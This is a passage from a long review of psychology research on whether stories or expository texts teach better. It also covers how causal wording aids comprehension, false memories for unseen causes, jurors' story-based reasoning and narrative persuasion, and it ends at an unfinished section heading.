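The exact average is also somewhat uncertain. Clinton and colleagues write that a 2010 study by Wolfe and Woodwyk found more knowledge-based inferences with exposition, but their table of effect sizes lists this result as an advantage for stories. A 2007 study by De Beni and colleagues has the opposite discrepancy. If the signs in the table are wrong, correcting the first would shift the average toward exposition, and correcting the second would shift it toward stories.

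Mar and colleagues consider the agreement between the two meta-analyses highly encouraging. The teams worked independently, but at least four studies appear in both analyses. One of these studies, with 250 adults aged 55 to 90, counts in favour of exposition in one analysis and of stories in the other, possibly because Clinton and colleagues looked only at questions that required an inference.

### Reviews and studies since 2022

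Later work has not replaced these two averages. *Narrating science* (Soares, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 36 studies of science texts, 20 of which compared a narrative with another kind of text. It did not calculate an average and covered research only up to 2019. Three of the 20 studies favoured exposition, four found no difference, and most of the others favoured the narrative on at least some tests.

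The review is most useful on delayed tests, for which Mar and colleagues had little evidence. In four of the studies, stories showed an advantage only after a delay, or a clearer one then. For example, high-school students who read about scientists' struggles did no better at first than those who read other texts, but did much better later. In seven more studies that favoured stories, the teaching lasted weeks. Soares and colleagues note that longer projects can include activities such as journals, field trips and experiments, which may account for some of the gains.

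They also cite three studies in which students remembered more of the story than of the science, just as a reader might remember Ana's bus better than the explanation of her heart valves.

*It's Easy to Put Oneself in the Shoes of Others* (2023), a school study of geography lessons, found no delayed advantage for narratives. Pupils read either personal narratives or a factual text about why people move to Cairo, then listed the reasons. Three weeks later, the average number of reasons had gone from 2.74 to 2.88 in one group and from 2.35 to 2.29 in the other. Neither group showed noticeable forgetting, so there was little forgetting that narratives could have reduced.

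*How sure am I?* (Zagato, Pizzigallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 407 Italian pupils in grades four to seven. Primary and secondary pupils did about equally well on narrative texts, but primary pupils did worse on expository texts and overestimated how well they had done. This fits the larger story advantage that Mar and colleagues found for younger people, though that difference was not statistically significant. However, the texts differed between grades, and every pupil read the narrative first, a fixed order that would have excluded the study from Mar and colleagues' analysis.

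*The Influence of Text Genre on Eye Movement Patterns During Reading* (2025) also found that people understood narrative text better. Results like these are evidence that readers do better with the stories researchers typically choose than with the expository texts they choose, but don't show why.

### Form, topic or vocabulary

Averaging over many texts can cancel out chance differences, such as one unusually dull essay, but not differences that recur from study to study. If stories tend to be about friendship and expository texts about photosynthesis, the average over 150 comparisons still includes the effect of topic.

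McCarthy and colleagues describe genres as clusters of texts that resemble one another in several ways, including purpose, content, structure and style, so researchers who compare naturally occurring texts change all of these together. *Children's Comprehension of Narrative and Expository Texts* notes that researchers also have no standard set of texts to use. That study at least gave both kinds of text equal numbers of factual and inferential questions, so that harder questions for one kind could not explain a difference in scores.

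Some evidence suggests that the advantage of stories is not just due to expository texts using longer words and sentences. Mar and colleagues found almost the same advantage whether or not researchers had controlled the difficulty of the texts (0.57 and 0.54), and Clinton and colleagues found no significant effect of matching readability. But common readability formulas count only words per sentence and syllables per word, so "mole" counts as an easy word even in a chemistry textbook. Clinton and colleagues cite one study that also controlled for word frequency and cohesion and still found better performance with narratives. These controls do not account for differences in topic or prior knowledge.

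Causal structure is equally hard to isolate. In a master's thesis, *Investigating the Differential Effects of Narrativization and Causal Structure of Stories*, Born (2025) varied causal structure and narrative style separately and found that only style significantly predicted how much people recalled. The study used just four stories, so it is weak evidence against the causal account, but it shows that the account needs a direct test, which neither meta-analysis provides.

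Mar and colleagues recommend considering the advantage of stories in education, but they warn against forcing all information into narrative form, especially material that writers don't usually present that way. They call for further research on when the advantage holds and how much of it comes from prior knowledge, coherence or a familiar structure. They also suggest that mixed forms, such as narrative journalism, might keep the appeal of a story while still explaining the subject.

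## Experiments that present the same content in different forms

Experimenters can separate the effect of a text's form from the effect of its topic by presenting the same scientific facts in a story and in an expository text, then testing readers on those facts. The story always has some extra content, because it needs a character and a goal, but the test can leave that out.

### A man in the bloodstream

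Wolfe and Mienko (2007), in *Learning and memory of factual content from narrative and expository text*, wrote three texts about the circulatory system, each about 370 words long. One is a story in which a man called Alex builds a machine that shrinks him, and a passing woman breathes him in. To get out, he holds on to an oxygen molecule, travels through the left side of the heart to a capillary, switches to a carbon dioxide molecule and returns through the right side to the lungs, where the woman breathes him out.

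The sequential text follows the blood around the same loops in a similar order, but without Alex. The topical text gives the facts in separate paragraphs on the heart, the blood vessels and the blood, as a textbook might. Comparing the story with the sequential text shows the effect of including Alex, while comparing the two expository texts shows the effect of causal order without a story.

Ninety psychology students took part, 30 for each text. They took a test on the circulatory system, studied their text for five minutes as if for an exam and did arithmetic for about three minutes. Then they wrote down everything they could remember and took the same test again. The test had 17 questions worth 40 points in total. Wolfe and Mienko measured learning as the points a student gained on the second attempt divided by the points missed on the first. A student who went from 10 points to 16 gained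 6 of a possible 30, a learning score of 0.20.

| | Story | Sequential text | Topical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning score | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Ideas recalled, whole text | 34% | 31% | 30% |
| Ideas recalled, 46 shared by all three texts | 38% | 42% | 41% |
| Sentences recalled | 51% | 36% | 36% |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. Story readers recalled many more of the sentences in their text, but had no such lead on the 46 ideas that all three texts contained. Counting only sentences would have made the experiment look like good evidence for stories.

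Soares and colleagues estimated the difference between the story and the two expository texts at −0.13 standard deviations for learning and 0.27 for recall, where a positive number favours the story. With only thirty readers per text, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from roughly −0.57 to 0.31 for learning and from −0.17 to 0.71 for recall. The meta-analysis by Mar and colleagues found an average advantage for stories of about half a standard deviation, which is compatible with the recall result but hard to reconcile with the learning result.

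The test also measures learning narrowly. Most of the questions ask for names, numbers and locations, such as how many chambers the heart has, and only one asks why something is so. At least 11 of the 40 points are for facts that appear in none of the three texts, including the technical names of two valves and the position of the heart's pacemaker. The test is a weak measure of whether readers understood the mechanism, and it doesn't measure whether they could apply it to a new case.

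### What readers already know

The averages were similar, but among people who read the expository texts, those who knew more beforehand recalled more (the correlation was .68 for the sequential text and .43 for the topical one). Among story readers, prior knowledge was almost unrelated to recall (.12).

With both texts, learning rose and then fell as students' scores on the first test increased. Students learned most from the story if they had scored about 4 points out of 40 on that test, and most from the sequential text if they had scored about 11. The average score was around 7.

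Wolfe and Mienko relate this to their "zone of learnability". Readers who know very little have nothing to connect the new facts to, while those who know nearly everything may read carelessly or have little left to learn. The topical text showed no such peak, which suggests that the curve is related to causal order, which the story and the sequential text share. But each curve comes from only 30 people, and students who already knew about the heart may have differed from the others in other ways, such as their interest in biology.

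Wolfe and Mienko think that knowledge matters less for a story because its readers concentrate on the events, whereas readers of exposition try to fit the facts into what they know. Wolfe and Woodwyk (2010), in *Processing and memory of information presented in narrative or expository texts*, tested this by having 61 students think aloud while they read about the circulatory system. Students who read the expository text mentioned more connections with things they already knew, and recalled more of the circulatory content, than students who read the narrative.

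The result here also depended on the scoring. Soares and colleagues report that the story group scored 0.57 standard deviations higher when every idea in the text counted, but 0.77 lower when only the ideas shared by both texts counted. The extra ideas that the story group remembered were story details, such as Ana's bus.

In a second experiment, 160 students read silently and then took a sentence recognition test. Story readers had better memory for what the text had stated (the textbase), while readers of exposition had a marginally stronger situation model. Soares and colleagues put these differences at 0.44 and 0.41 standard deviations, and at 0.19 and 0.22 on a later test.

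People can also read the same text in different ways. In a 1994 experiment by Zwaan, which Wolfe and Mienko describe, some people read a text as a news story and others read it as literature. Those who thought it was news better remembered inferences that drew on their own knowledge. So part of a story's effect may come from what people expect stories to be for.

Younger readers may behave differently. Kraal, Koornneef and colleagues (2017), in *Processing of expository and narrative texts by low- and high-comprehending children*, found that second graders made more inferences, including knowledge-based ones, with narrative texts than with expository texts. One likely reason is that seven-year-olds know a lot about families and friends but not much about science, while an undergraduate reading about the heart knows at least some biology.

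### Textbooks, discoveries and games

A story of 378 words gives readers little time to get involved. Wolfe and Mienko report that Cunningham and Gall compared much longer texts in 1990, a 41-page textbook passage and a 44-page narrative version. Students improved from the first test to the second by about the same amount with both, so the greater length did not give the story an advantage.

Alvermann, Hynd and Qian (1995) gave ninth graders a science text about ideas that contradict common sense. Those who read it as exposition did better than those who read it as narrative on short-answer questions and on questions that asked them to apply what they had read. Soares and colleagues calculate large differences of 0.88 and 0.90 standard deviations. The groups did not differ on true/false questions, perhaps because recognising a correct statement is easier than producing one.

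The best-known result in favour of stories comes from an experiment that Arya and Maul published in 2012, with 209 pupils in nine middle-school classrooms. Each pupil read one text about radioactive elements and one about seeing planets through a telescope. One was a discovery story with Marie Curie or Galileo as the main character, and the other was expository. *Discovery stories in the science classroom*, the dissertation behind the experiment, describes the versions as equivalent in accuracy, coherence, readability and even elements of human interest. They differed in the elements of a discovery: the scientists' love of their work, what they knew at the start, what they didn't know and how they found out.

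Soares and colleagues calculated that the story had an advantage of 0.43 standard deviations for the telescope and 0.17 for radioactivity immediately after reading. On a delayed test, the advantage was 0.95 for the two topics together. Pupils with little prior knowledge benefited most, as in Wolfe and Mienko's experiment, although the eighth graders gained nothing from the story about radioactivity.

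These figures don't isolate the effect of story form. Arya and Maul (2021), in *Why Sociocultural Context Matters in the Science of Reading*, note that the discovery stories were slightly longer because of the added narrative context. That context includes the steps by which a scientist reached a conclusion, so learning how Galileo came to believe something also gives readers a reason to believe it. Alex's shrinking machine gives them no such reason to believe anything about the heart. An expository text that laid out Galileo's observations without his hopes and worries might have worked as well.

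Players of narrative games take part in the story, unlike readers of a text. Adams and colleagues, in *Narrative games for learning* (2012), had college students play Crystal Island to learn about pathogens or Cache 17 to learn how electromechanical devices work. Players of Crystal Island did worse on tests of retention and transfer than students who saw the same material in a slideshow. Removing the story from Cache 17 made no significant difference to learning.

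Comparing a game with a slideshow can't show whether the story or the playing reduced learning. An earlier experiment with eighth graders, by McQuiggan and colleagues (2008), is more helpful because it included a version with only a minimal story. Pupils learned most from the expository material, less from the minimal story and least from the full one. According to Soares and colleagues, pupils given the full story scored 0.99 standard deviations below those given the exposition and 0.32 below those given the minimal story. So about a third of the gap came with the richer story, and the rest came with the move from exposition to a game with a minimal story.

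### When the plot needs the science

The story about Galileo helps learning while the one in Cache 17 doesn't, perhaps because the plot of Cache 17 is separate from its lessons. In *Training Transferable Knowledge with Games*, Pilegard writes that the plot is about finding stolen art, while the lessons are about electromechanical devices, so a player can care about the art and treat the devices as an interruption. Pilegard adds that games push players forward, whereas learning that transfers to new cases is slow and takes effort.

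The counterfactual test for causal links clarifies the difference. If blood did not release carbon dioxide into the lungs, Alex could not have escaped by holding on to a carbon dioxide molecule, so that fact is a cause of the ending, and readers have to take it in to follow the plot. But Alex would still have escaped if the left atrium had a different name. Wolfe and Mienko point out that one could tell the story without naming the chambers of the heart, and that readers could follow it while paying little attention to such facts.

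If this is right, Alex's story should teach gas exchange better than it teaches the names of the chambers. Wolfe and Mienko didn't report separate results for the two, and they awarded most of the test's points for facts that the plot doesn't need. A fairer test of the story might have included a question about what would happen to someone whose lungs stopped removing carbon dioxide from the blood.

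A 1993 study by Maria and Junge shows the competition between plot and science more directly. Fifth graders who read a science story wrote much longer recalls than those who read exposition, by 1.07 standard deviations. But they recalled few scientific ideas, and the difference between the groups on those was only 0.20 standard deviations and not significant.

Wolfe and Mienko suggest that stories suit subjects with events in them, such as history, better than anatomy or mathematics, where much of the content is structure. Telling how something was discovered is a convenient way to make a story about a scientific topic that has no events of its own. Curie's and Galileo's discoveries, for example, are historical events, and readers need the scientific facts to follow the plot.

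A 2024 experiment by Tobler, Sinha and colleagues used this approach on a very abstract topic, the random movement of molecules in cells. Learning and the Brain, a site for teachers, describes the three versions. One group read a textbook-style explanation. Another read a story about the scientists who worked it out, in which Maud Menten connects the motion of particles under Robert Brown's microscope with the motion of molecules in cells. A third group read a story as an introduction and then a more technical passage.

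When the researchers tested transfer, students who knew less about the topic benefited from the story alone, while students who knew more benefited from the story followed by exposition. One explanation is that a story's familiar structure leaves beginners more working memory for the science, while more advanced students need only a reminder of what they know before reading the details. The Learning Scientists' *Enhancing Learning Through Storytelling* reports the researchers' view that the story worked mainly by preparing students for the abstract content. If so, a story can help without explaining the whole mechanism.

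Nobody has yet established how closely a writer needs to tie the facts to the plot. *Effectiveness of informative narratives*, the DFG's description of a German research project that ran from 2020 to 2025, says that the few earlier comparisons of informative narratives with expository texts had found no benefit from the narratives. The project planned to compare stories that build the facts into the plot with stories that merely surround the facts, and to tell some readers to read for entertainment and others for knowledge.

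### Feeling that one has understood

People who read an explanation outside a laboratory rarely take a test afterwards. They judge for themselves whether they have understood it, and a reader who wrongly feels sure won't go back over the difficult part. These judgements are poor even with ordinary texts. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Prinz and colleagues found an average correlation of only .24 between how well readers thought they had understood different texts and how well they actually had.

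Golke, Hagen and Wittwer (2019), in *Lost in narrative*, compared plain exposition with informative narratives, which are expository texts with a storyline added around the concepts. In two experiments, with 63 and 70 university students, readers of the narratives understood the concepts no better than readers of plain exposition, and sometimes less well. They also often overestimated their understanding more, whether they predicted their results before the test, estimated them afterwards or rated their confidence in individual answers. In some cases they were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

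Students can overestimate their scores by more without being more confident. Suppose a student expects to get 8 questions out of 10 right and gets 6. If a storyline lowers the score to 5 and the student still expects 8, the overestimate grows from 2 to 3 with no change in confidence. Whether the overestimate grows because confidence rises or because scores fall, the feeling of understanding becomes a worse guide to actual understanding.

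Golke and colleagues suspect that a storyline leads people to read for the story and pay less attention to the concepts and how well they understand them. In their second experiment, the overestimation seemed strongest in readers with a low need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy hard thinking less. These readers also became more absorbed in the plot. The researchers did not assign this trait, so this evidence is correlational, and something else about these readers might explain the pattern.

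A 1999 experiment by Barron Ruiz and two co-authors, which compared reading to study with reading for entertainment, fits this account. People reading to study evaluated the text more and remarked more often that they lacked background knowledge. The difference was greater for expository texts than for narratives. However, scores on the comprehension test did not depend on the purpose. People reading for entertainment may understand as much, but they seem to notice less often that they lack background knowledge.

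Knellesen, Händel and Golke (2023), in *Effects of reading instructions on preservice teachers' judgment biases*, tried to correct such misjudgements with reading instructions. Their second experiment, with 164 trainee teachers, confirmed that instructions without further support were not enough to make the judgements accurate. They suggest that the effect of the instructions might also depend on the text.

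By contrast, the Italian primary pupils in Zagato and colleagues' study overestimated themselves on expository texts, on which they also did worse. Golke and colleagues kept the concepts the same and tested adults. The two findings are compatible if readers overestimate themselves most on whichever form they understand least.

Other feelings about a text are equally poor substitutes for a test. The Learning Scientists report that in the experiment on moving molecules, stories also contributed to higher self-efficacy, the belief that one can manage a task. That belief accompanied real gains for some students, but the confidence in Golke and colleagues' experiments did not.

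Ameseder (2025), in *Incidental learning from science journalism*, compared health articles written as chronological narratives with articles in the usual news format, which gives the most important information first. The readers were Austrians without expert knowledge. After the first paragraph, those reading the narrative were less interested than those reading the news version. Their interest then rose above that of the news readers and stayed higher until the end. Some people may therefore stop reading a narrative before it begins to interest them.

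### Stating the causes without telling a story

A writer can also make an expository text easier to connect by stating its causal links. Here is an invented passage on a leaking valve, before and after such a revision:

> **Before:** The valve between the left atrium and the left ventricle may leak. The ventricle gets bigger over the years.

If the valve between the left atrium and the left ventricle leaks, some blood flows back into the atrium at each beat. The ventricle receives this blood again along with fresh blood from the lungs. It therefore has more to hold and pump, and over the years it gets bigger.

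The first version contains two true statements that a cardiologist would easily connect. A beginner might take the bigger ventricle for a separate symptom, or even for the cause of the leak. The revision adds the missing steps and the words "if" and "so", but no story elements such as a character with a goal.

Britton and Gülgöz (1991) revised a textbook passage about the American air war in Vietnam. They used a computer version of Kintsch and van Dijk's model of reading to find the places where a new sentence connected with nothing the reader still had in mind. They repaired each place, for example by using the same term for the same thing throughout or by stating something the original only implied. Students recalled more of the revised passage and did better on questions that required inferences.

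Long, Wilson and colleagues (2006) explain why this kind of revision should work. If a text helps readers connect its ideas more easily or accurately, they form a representation they can use to answer questions about what the text says. But many of Britton and Gülgöz's repairs concerned shared terms rather than causes, so their results support the broader claim that connected texts are better, not the causal account specifically.

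Linderholm and colleagues (2000) revised the causal structure of texts. They put events in the order in which they happened, stated goals that the original had left implicit, and repaired places where a cause was missing, poorly explained or too far from its effect. The revisions helped both skilled and less skilled readers recall and understand a difficult text, but not an easy one, perhaps because readers of an easy text can supply the links themselves. The experiment does not fully separate causal structure from narrative, though, because people's goals are among the things that make a text a narrative.

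#### Leaving work for the reader

McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996) found that whether a writer should state every link depends on the reader and on the test. They wrote four versions of a text about heart disease by adding or leaving out two kinds of connection, those between neighbouring sentences and those between each paragraph and the overall topic. They gave each pupil one version, then measured the pupil's memory for the text and understanding of the situation it described.

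Pupils who knew little about the heart did best with the most connected version. Those who knew more did better with the least connected version on questions that required inference or problem solving and when sorting key words into groups, but not on recall or questions about stated facts. Readers without the knowledge could not fill the gaps in the text, but the researchers argue that the gaps forced knowledgeable readers to work out the connections, and that this work built a better situation model.

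The same idea may explain why people remembered moderately related sentence pairs best in the experiments by Keenan and colleagues and by Myers and colleagues. An inference helps only readers who can make it. A medical student might learn more from the short version of the leaking valve text, while a patient would probably do better with the long one. The long version is safer when the writer doesn't know the reader, because a knowledgeable reader still remembers it well.

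#### What "because" leaves out

Readers may have to infer part of a causal explanation even when the text uses a word like "because". Noordman, Vonk and Kempff (1992) studied sentences in unfamiliar expository texts, such as one explaining that certain chemicals serve as propellants in spray cans *because* they do not react with other substances. To see why this is a reason, a reader has to infer the unstated premise that a propellant must not react with the can's other contents.

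In ordinary reading, people showed no sign of making this inference. They seemed to accept from the word "because" that a reason existed, and read on. They could make the inference, and did when their task required it, for instance when they needed that information to answer a question.

This limits what connectives can do. Readers can follow the two sentences about Katie's bonfire without a "because", since everyone knows what water does to fire. The sentence about propellants has a "because", but most readers don't know the principle behind it. It still reads smoothly, so they get no sign that they have missed a step, which may be one source of the unjustified confidence that Golke and colleagues measured. A better revision would explain that a propellant must not react with the contents of the can, so manufacturers use chemicals that react with almost nothing.

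### Story form or causal order

Separating the effect of a story from the effect of causal order would ideally take four texts, one for each combination of story or no story and causal order or no causal order. Wolfe and Mienko wrote three of them, leaving out the story without causal order. That text would be very odd, because Alex would have to visit all the chambers of the heart, then all the blood vessels, and only then meet the blood that carried him there. Experimenters can measure what a story adds to a causally ordered text, but they can hardly remove the causal order from a story and still have a story.

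In Wolfe and Mienko's results, neither the story form nor the sequential order seems to add much. Readers recalled 38% of the shared ideas from the story, 42% from the sequential text and 41% from the topical text. Learning scores for the sequential text were within 0.03 of those for each of the other two. However, the two expository texts stated largely the same causal relations, so the experiment varied only their order. Linderholm and colleagues also supplied missing causes, and they found a benefit with their difficult text.

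Romero, Paris and Brem, in *Children's Comprehension and Local-to-Global Recall of Narrative and Expository Texts*, offer some evidence that overall structure matters. They controlled for several factors that earlier studies had not separated from text form, and found that 32 fourth graders retold more of a narrative than of an expository text but did equally well with both on a task about local details. A story may help children connect the parts of a text without helping them understand any one part. An ordered exposition might do the same, but the experiment did not include one.

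For adults who have to learn the same facts, the evidence suggests that story form itself accounts for at most a small part of the advantage of stories, and possibly none. Much of what story readers remember is the story itself rather than those facts. Explicit causes are a more likely explanation because they have also helped readers of texts that were not stories, though mainly when the text was hard or the readers knew too little to infer the causes themselves. The experiments used different texts, readers and tests, so these contributions can't be expressed as percentages.

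The main obstacle to this conclusion is the delayed result for Curie and Galileo. An advantage of 0.95 standard deviations is too large to dismiss, and it appeared on a test of the concepts, not of the scientists' lives. It could come from the story or from the account of how the scientists reached their conclusions. An experiment could separate the two by adding a third version that presents the observations and reasoning in order and explains what each observation ruled out, without mentioning Curie or Galileo.

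## Experiments on how stories lead people to supply missing evidence

In the experiments on learning, the texts stated the facts and the researchers checked how many of them readers took in. Stories can also lead readers to believe things the text never states, such as that a moth had stopped Nadia's clock. This does no harm if the writer knew the moth was the cause, but if the writer was only guessing, readers end up believing an explanation that nobody has evidence for.

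### When an ending feels like an explanation

Velleman (2003), in *Narrative Explanation*, gives a philosophical version of this worry. He starts by asking what turns a series of events into a story. The philosopher Noël Carroll had answered that earlier events must cause later ones, judged by much the same standard as the counterfactual test for causal networks. In Carroll's example, Aristarchus proposed that the earth goes round the sun, and Copernicus rediscovered this centuries later. If Aristarchus had no influence on Copernicus, Carroll thinks this is not a narrative.

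Velleman replies with a tale from Aristotle. A man murders Mitys, and later a statue of Mitys falls on the murderer and kills him. This is a good story even if the statue fell by accident, and Velleman thinks that is because the first death makes the audience indignant and the second satisfies their indignation. Some emotions, such as fear, can arise suddenly and drive people to act. Others, such as grief, grow out of earlier feelings and tend to last. A story leads its audience from the first sort to the second. The final emotion also responds to what came before, since grief at a tragic ending is grief for the hopes the story raised. The audience then knows how it feels about the events as a whole, though it may not know how they came about.

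According to Velleman, the danger of stories is that the audience "mistakes emotional closure for intellectual closure". People tend to believe the account that best explains an event, which is reasonable if the account explains what caused it. But a story can make people feel they understand an event without giving its causes, and they then believe the story for no good reason. The plot of *Oedipus Rex* depends on a highly improbable run of coincidences. Velleman suggests that we accept it anyway because we know what it is like to run from a disaster and find that we have been running towards it. Because stories can mislead in this way, he warns legal philosophers against celebrating their use in court.

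Velleman calls a plot without causality absurd, and he thinks audiences can avoid the error if they are on their guard. Farrell (2024), in *Causal properties of narrative explanations tell us what they are*, disagrees with him about what makes a narrative explanatory. She looks at historical sciences such as evolutionary biology and identifies narrative explanations by their causal properties. They may disagree partly because they use different examples. A biologist who explains how a species arose has to justify causal claims in a way that Sophocles did not.

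Velleman supports his argument only with examples, but psychologists could test it. If he is right, people who hear a story with a satisfying ending should feel surer that they know the causes than people who hear the same events without one. The best-known experiments test whether people supply a cause they never saw, which is a slightly different question.

### Remembering a cause that nobody showed

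In *Event completion*, Strickland and Keil (2011) made films of about half a minute in which someone kicked a ball, threw a card or putted a golf ball. For the incomplete versions, they cut about 11 frames, a little over a third of a second, to remove the moment when the foot met the ball or the card left the hand.

One group of viewers then saw the ball in flight. A second group saw something irrelevant from the same scene, such as a person walking. A third group saw the same footage as the first, but in four or five segments that ran in reverse order. Afterwards, everyone looked at still pictures and said whether each had been in the film. The table gives the share of "yes" answers to the picture of the missing moment.

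| Version of the film | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in flight after the cut | 74% | 55% |
| Irrelevant footage after the cut | 51% | 28% |
| Segments in reverse order | 47% | 27% |

The groups did not differ on other pictures that were missing from the film, such as one in which the player wore different clothes, so seeing the ball's flight had not simply made people more likely to say yes in general. Viewers also did not need time to forget before making the error. When the picture of the missing moment came first, about one second after the film, viewers who had seen the flight accepted it in 78% of cases in one experiment and 80% in the other.

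About half the answers in the first experiment were wrong even when the film did not show the ball's flight, perhaps because a leg swinging at a ball is enough to suggest a kick. Showing the flight raised the error rate by 23 to 28 percentage points. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only about 19 people and each person saw only two or three incomplete films, but the second experiment found the same pattern with new films.

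Other researchers have also found that people fill in missing moments. *How does it end?* (2024) describes experiments by Papenmeier and colleagues, who asked viewers about the missing moment straight after it and concluded that they work backwards from what comes next more than they predict what is about to happen. Kominsky, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Causality and continuity close the gaps in event representations*, found that people filled in the gap just as often when the scene was unfamiliar, so the effect doesn't depend on experience with a particular kind of event, such as football. Boger and Strickland (2025) list the effect among the well-documented distortions of memory.

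#### Oranges on the floor

Hannigan and Reinitz showed in 2001 that people also make this error with picture stories, which are closer to narrative texts. Participants viewed slides of everyday routines. Some saw oranges on the floor of a shop and later thought they had also seen a slide of a woman taking an orange from the bottom of the pile.

Mirandola and Toffalini (2016), in *Arousal—But Not Valence—Reduces False Memories at Retrieval*, used the same kind of test with 75 Italian students and eight episodes. In an episode about a family dinner, for example, the students saw pieces of a broken bottle on the floor but not how it broke. About 15 minutes later, they were asked whether they had seen a photograph of a child knocking the bottle over. The rate of wrong "yes" answers varied a great deal between episodes. An error rate from such an experiment therefore depends heavily on the pictures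 and is not a general measure of how often people invent causes.

Just before the test, the students looked at unrelated pictures that were either emotionally arousing or neutral. Those who saw arousing pictures, pleasant or unpleasant, made fewer errors about causes. So emotion doesn't always make people worse at telling what they saw from what they inferred. This doesn't count against Velleman, who is concerned with emotions that the story itself arouses and resolves.

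People make this error mostly about causes. *False Memories for Ending of Events* (2023) reports that they rarely recognise an unseen consequence as something they saw. Someone who sees the child knock over the bottle will seldom claim to have seen the broken glass, probably because broken glass needs an explanation, while a falling bottle makes sense whether or not it breaks.

Knowing more can make this error more likely. According to *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion* (2023), older children and adolescents make it more often than younger children because they know more about what causes what. A small child who sees a waiter mopping a table may not think of a customer spilling a glass of water, and so would not falsely remember the spill.

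Single sentences can have a similar effect. In *Remembering pragmatic inferences*, Chan and McDermott describe people who hear that a flimsy shelf "weakened" under the weight of the books and later remember hearing that it broke. *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences* (2021) suggests that readers make fewer such errors if they picture the action while reading.

### How jurors complete a case

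A jury hears evidence in pieces and usually out of order, because each witness tells only what they know. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors turn these pieces into a story about what happened, then learn from the judge what each verdict requires and choose the one that best fits their story. According to this story model, jurors base their decision on the story and not directly on the evidence.

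The stories jurors construct about a case include events that were not in the evidence. Pennington and Hastie interviewed mock jurors for a study published in 1986 and found that the jurors had inferred about 45% of the events they mentioned, such as what somebody wanted or intended.

Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, set out what makes jurors accept a story and feel confident in it:

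- *Coverage* is how much of the evidence the story accounts for.
- *Coherence* combines consistency, plausibility and completeness. A story is plausible if it matches what the juror knows about the world, and complete if none of its expected parts is missing.
- *Uniqueness* means that no other coherent story explains the same evidence.

A story's completeness depends partly on the motives and plans that connect one episode to the next, and jurors usually have to infer these. When a juror guesses at a motive, the story becomes more complete, so the juror has more confidence in it even though the guess added no evidence.

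The trial of O.J. Simpson, whom a jury acquitted in 1995 of murdering his ex-wife and another man, shows how one fact can fit opposing stories. Nobody had witnessed the killings, but acquaintances had found Simpson cheerful early that evening. The prosecution explained that he was cheerful because he had decided to solve his problems by killing his ex-wife, while the defence said it was just an ordinary evening. His cheerfulness favours one story over the other only if a man planning a murder is more likely, or less likely, to be cheerful than a man who is not.

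#### The same evidence in two orders

Pennington and Hastie tested the model with a real case in which Johnson had killed Caldwell. The prosecution called it murder, and the defence called it self-defence. OnFiction's *Juries and stories* (2011) summarises two of the experiments, which Pennington and Hastie published together in 1988. In the first, people read 119 statements, gave a verdict and then took an unexpected memory test. Those who had voted guilty recognised more of the statements from the prosecution's story. They also wrongly recognised more statements that followed from that story but that they had never read. People who had voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story.

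This does not show that the stories led to the verdicts. People might choose a verdict first and then make up a story to justify it, as Pennington and Hastie (1987) point out in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*.

In the second experiment, they therefore changed how easy each story was to construct. They played 130 students a recording of 100 sentences of evidence, 50 for each side. The sentences were either in story order, the order in which the events happened, or in witness order, the order in which the witnesses gave them at the trial. The prosecution's evidence always came first. The table shows how many students in each group voted guilty.

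| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Rearranging the sentences could raise the conviction rate from 31% to 78%. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from roughly 26 to 68 percentage points, so the effect is large but the estimate is imprecise. When both sides used the same order, the two effects nearly cancelled out. The students also rated evidence in story order as stronger, and OnFiction reports that people were most confident in their verdicts when they heard the evidence in that order.

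In a further experiment, which Pennington and Hastie published in 1992, the ease of constructing a story again affected verdicts, but people remembered the evidence equally well in all conditions. The effect on verdicts was therefore not simply a result of better memory. It is harder to say whether story order improved understanding. It may have helped people see how strong a case really was, or it may have made a weak case look strong. The conviction rates alone can't separate these possibilities, because the experiment had no independent measure of how strong each case was.

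The order of evidence does not always matter this much. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* (2022) describes a 2020 experiment in which some mock jurors received the incriminating evidence first. They leaned strongly towards conviction halfway through, but this did not last once they had the rest of the evidence. Unlike Pennington and Hastie, who changed whether each side's evidence formed a story, this experiment changed which side's evidence came first.

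Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, conclude that jurors pay too much attention to whether a story is consistent and plausible, and too little to whether the witnesses are credible and how strongly each piece of evidence supports the conclusion drawn from it. They also note that their studies left out extremely violent and racially charged cases, and that a few mock jurors did not seem to reason as the model describes. The Simpson case was both violent and racially charged, so their account of it applies the model but does not test it.

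### When a story helps weak facts

Krause and Rucker (2020), in *Strategic Storytelling*, found in three experiments that putting strong evidence in a story can make it less persuasive. In one experiment, people read facts about an invented mobile phone. The facts appeared either on their own or inside a story, and were either strong (the phone survives a fall of 30 feet) or weak (it survives a fall of 3 feet). The story made the weak facts more persuasive and the strong facts less so.

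Another experiment measured whether people would agree to give their email address to learn more about a flu medicine. After reading strong facts about the medicine, 34% agreed. When the same facts came inside a story, only 18% did.

Krause and Rucker's explanation is that people argue less with a story while they are following it. A story therefore helps weak facts, which readers would otherwise challenge, but it can make strong facts less persuasive because readers think about them less. Readers can't judge the facts in a story by how compelling they find it, and writers with the least evidence have the most to gain from using one.

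The result depends on how the writer structures the story. Krause-Galoni and Rucker, in *Fact versus Fiction*, found that readers thought more about a story's arguments when these were grouped together rather than spread through the plot, without becoming less absorbed in the story. Strong arguments can persuade well when grouped this way. All this research concerns advertising, and people may read more critically when they want to learn how something works.

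A claim's position in the plot also affects how readily readers accept it. In *The Role of Causality in Information Acceptance in Narratives*, Dahlstrom (2010) placed factual claims either at points on which later events depended or at points on which nothing depended. Readers accepted the claims more readily when later events depended on them. In Alex's story, later events depend on the release of carbon dioxide into the lungs. A reader who goes along with his escape has in effect already accepted that claim, and would have done so just as easily if it were false. Making the plot depend on a claim may therefore help a story teach a fact, but it can also help the story spread an error.

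### What is left after a day

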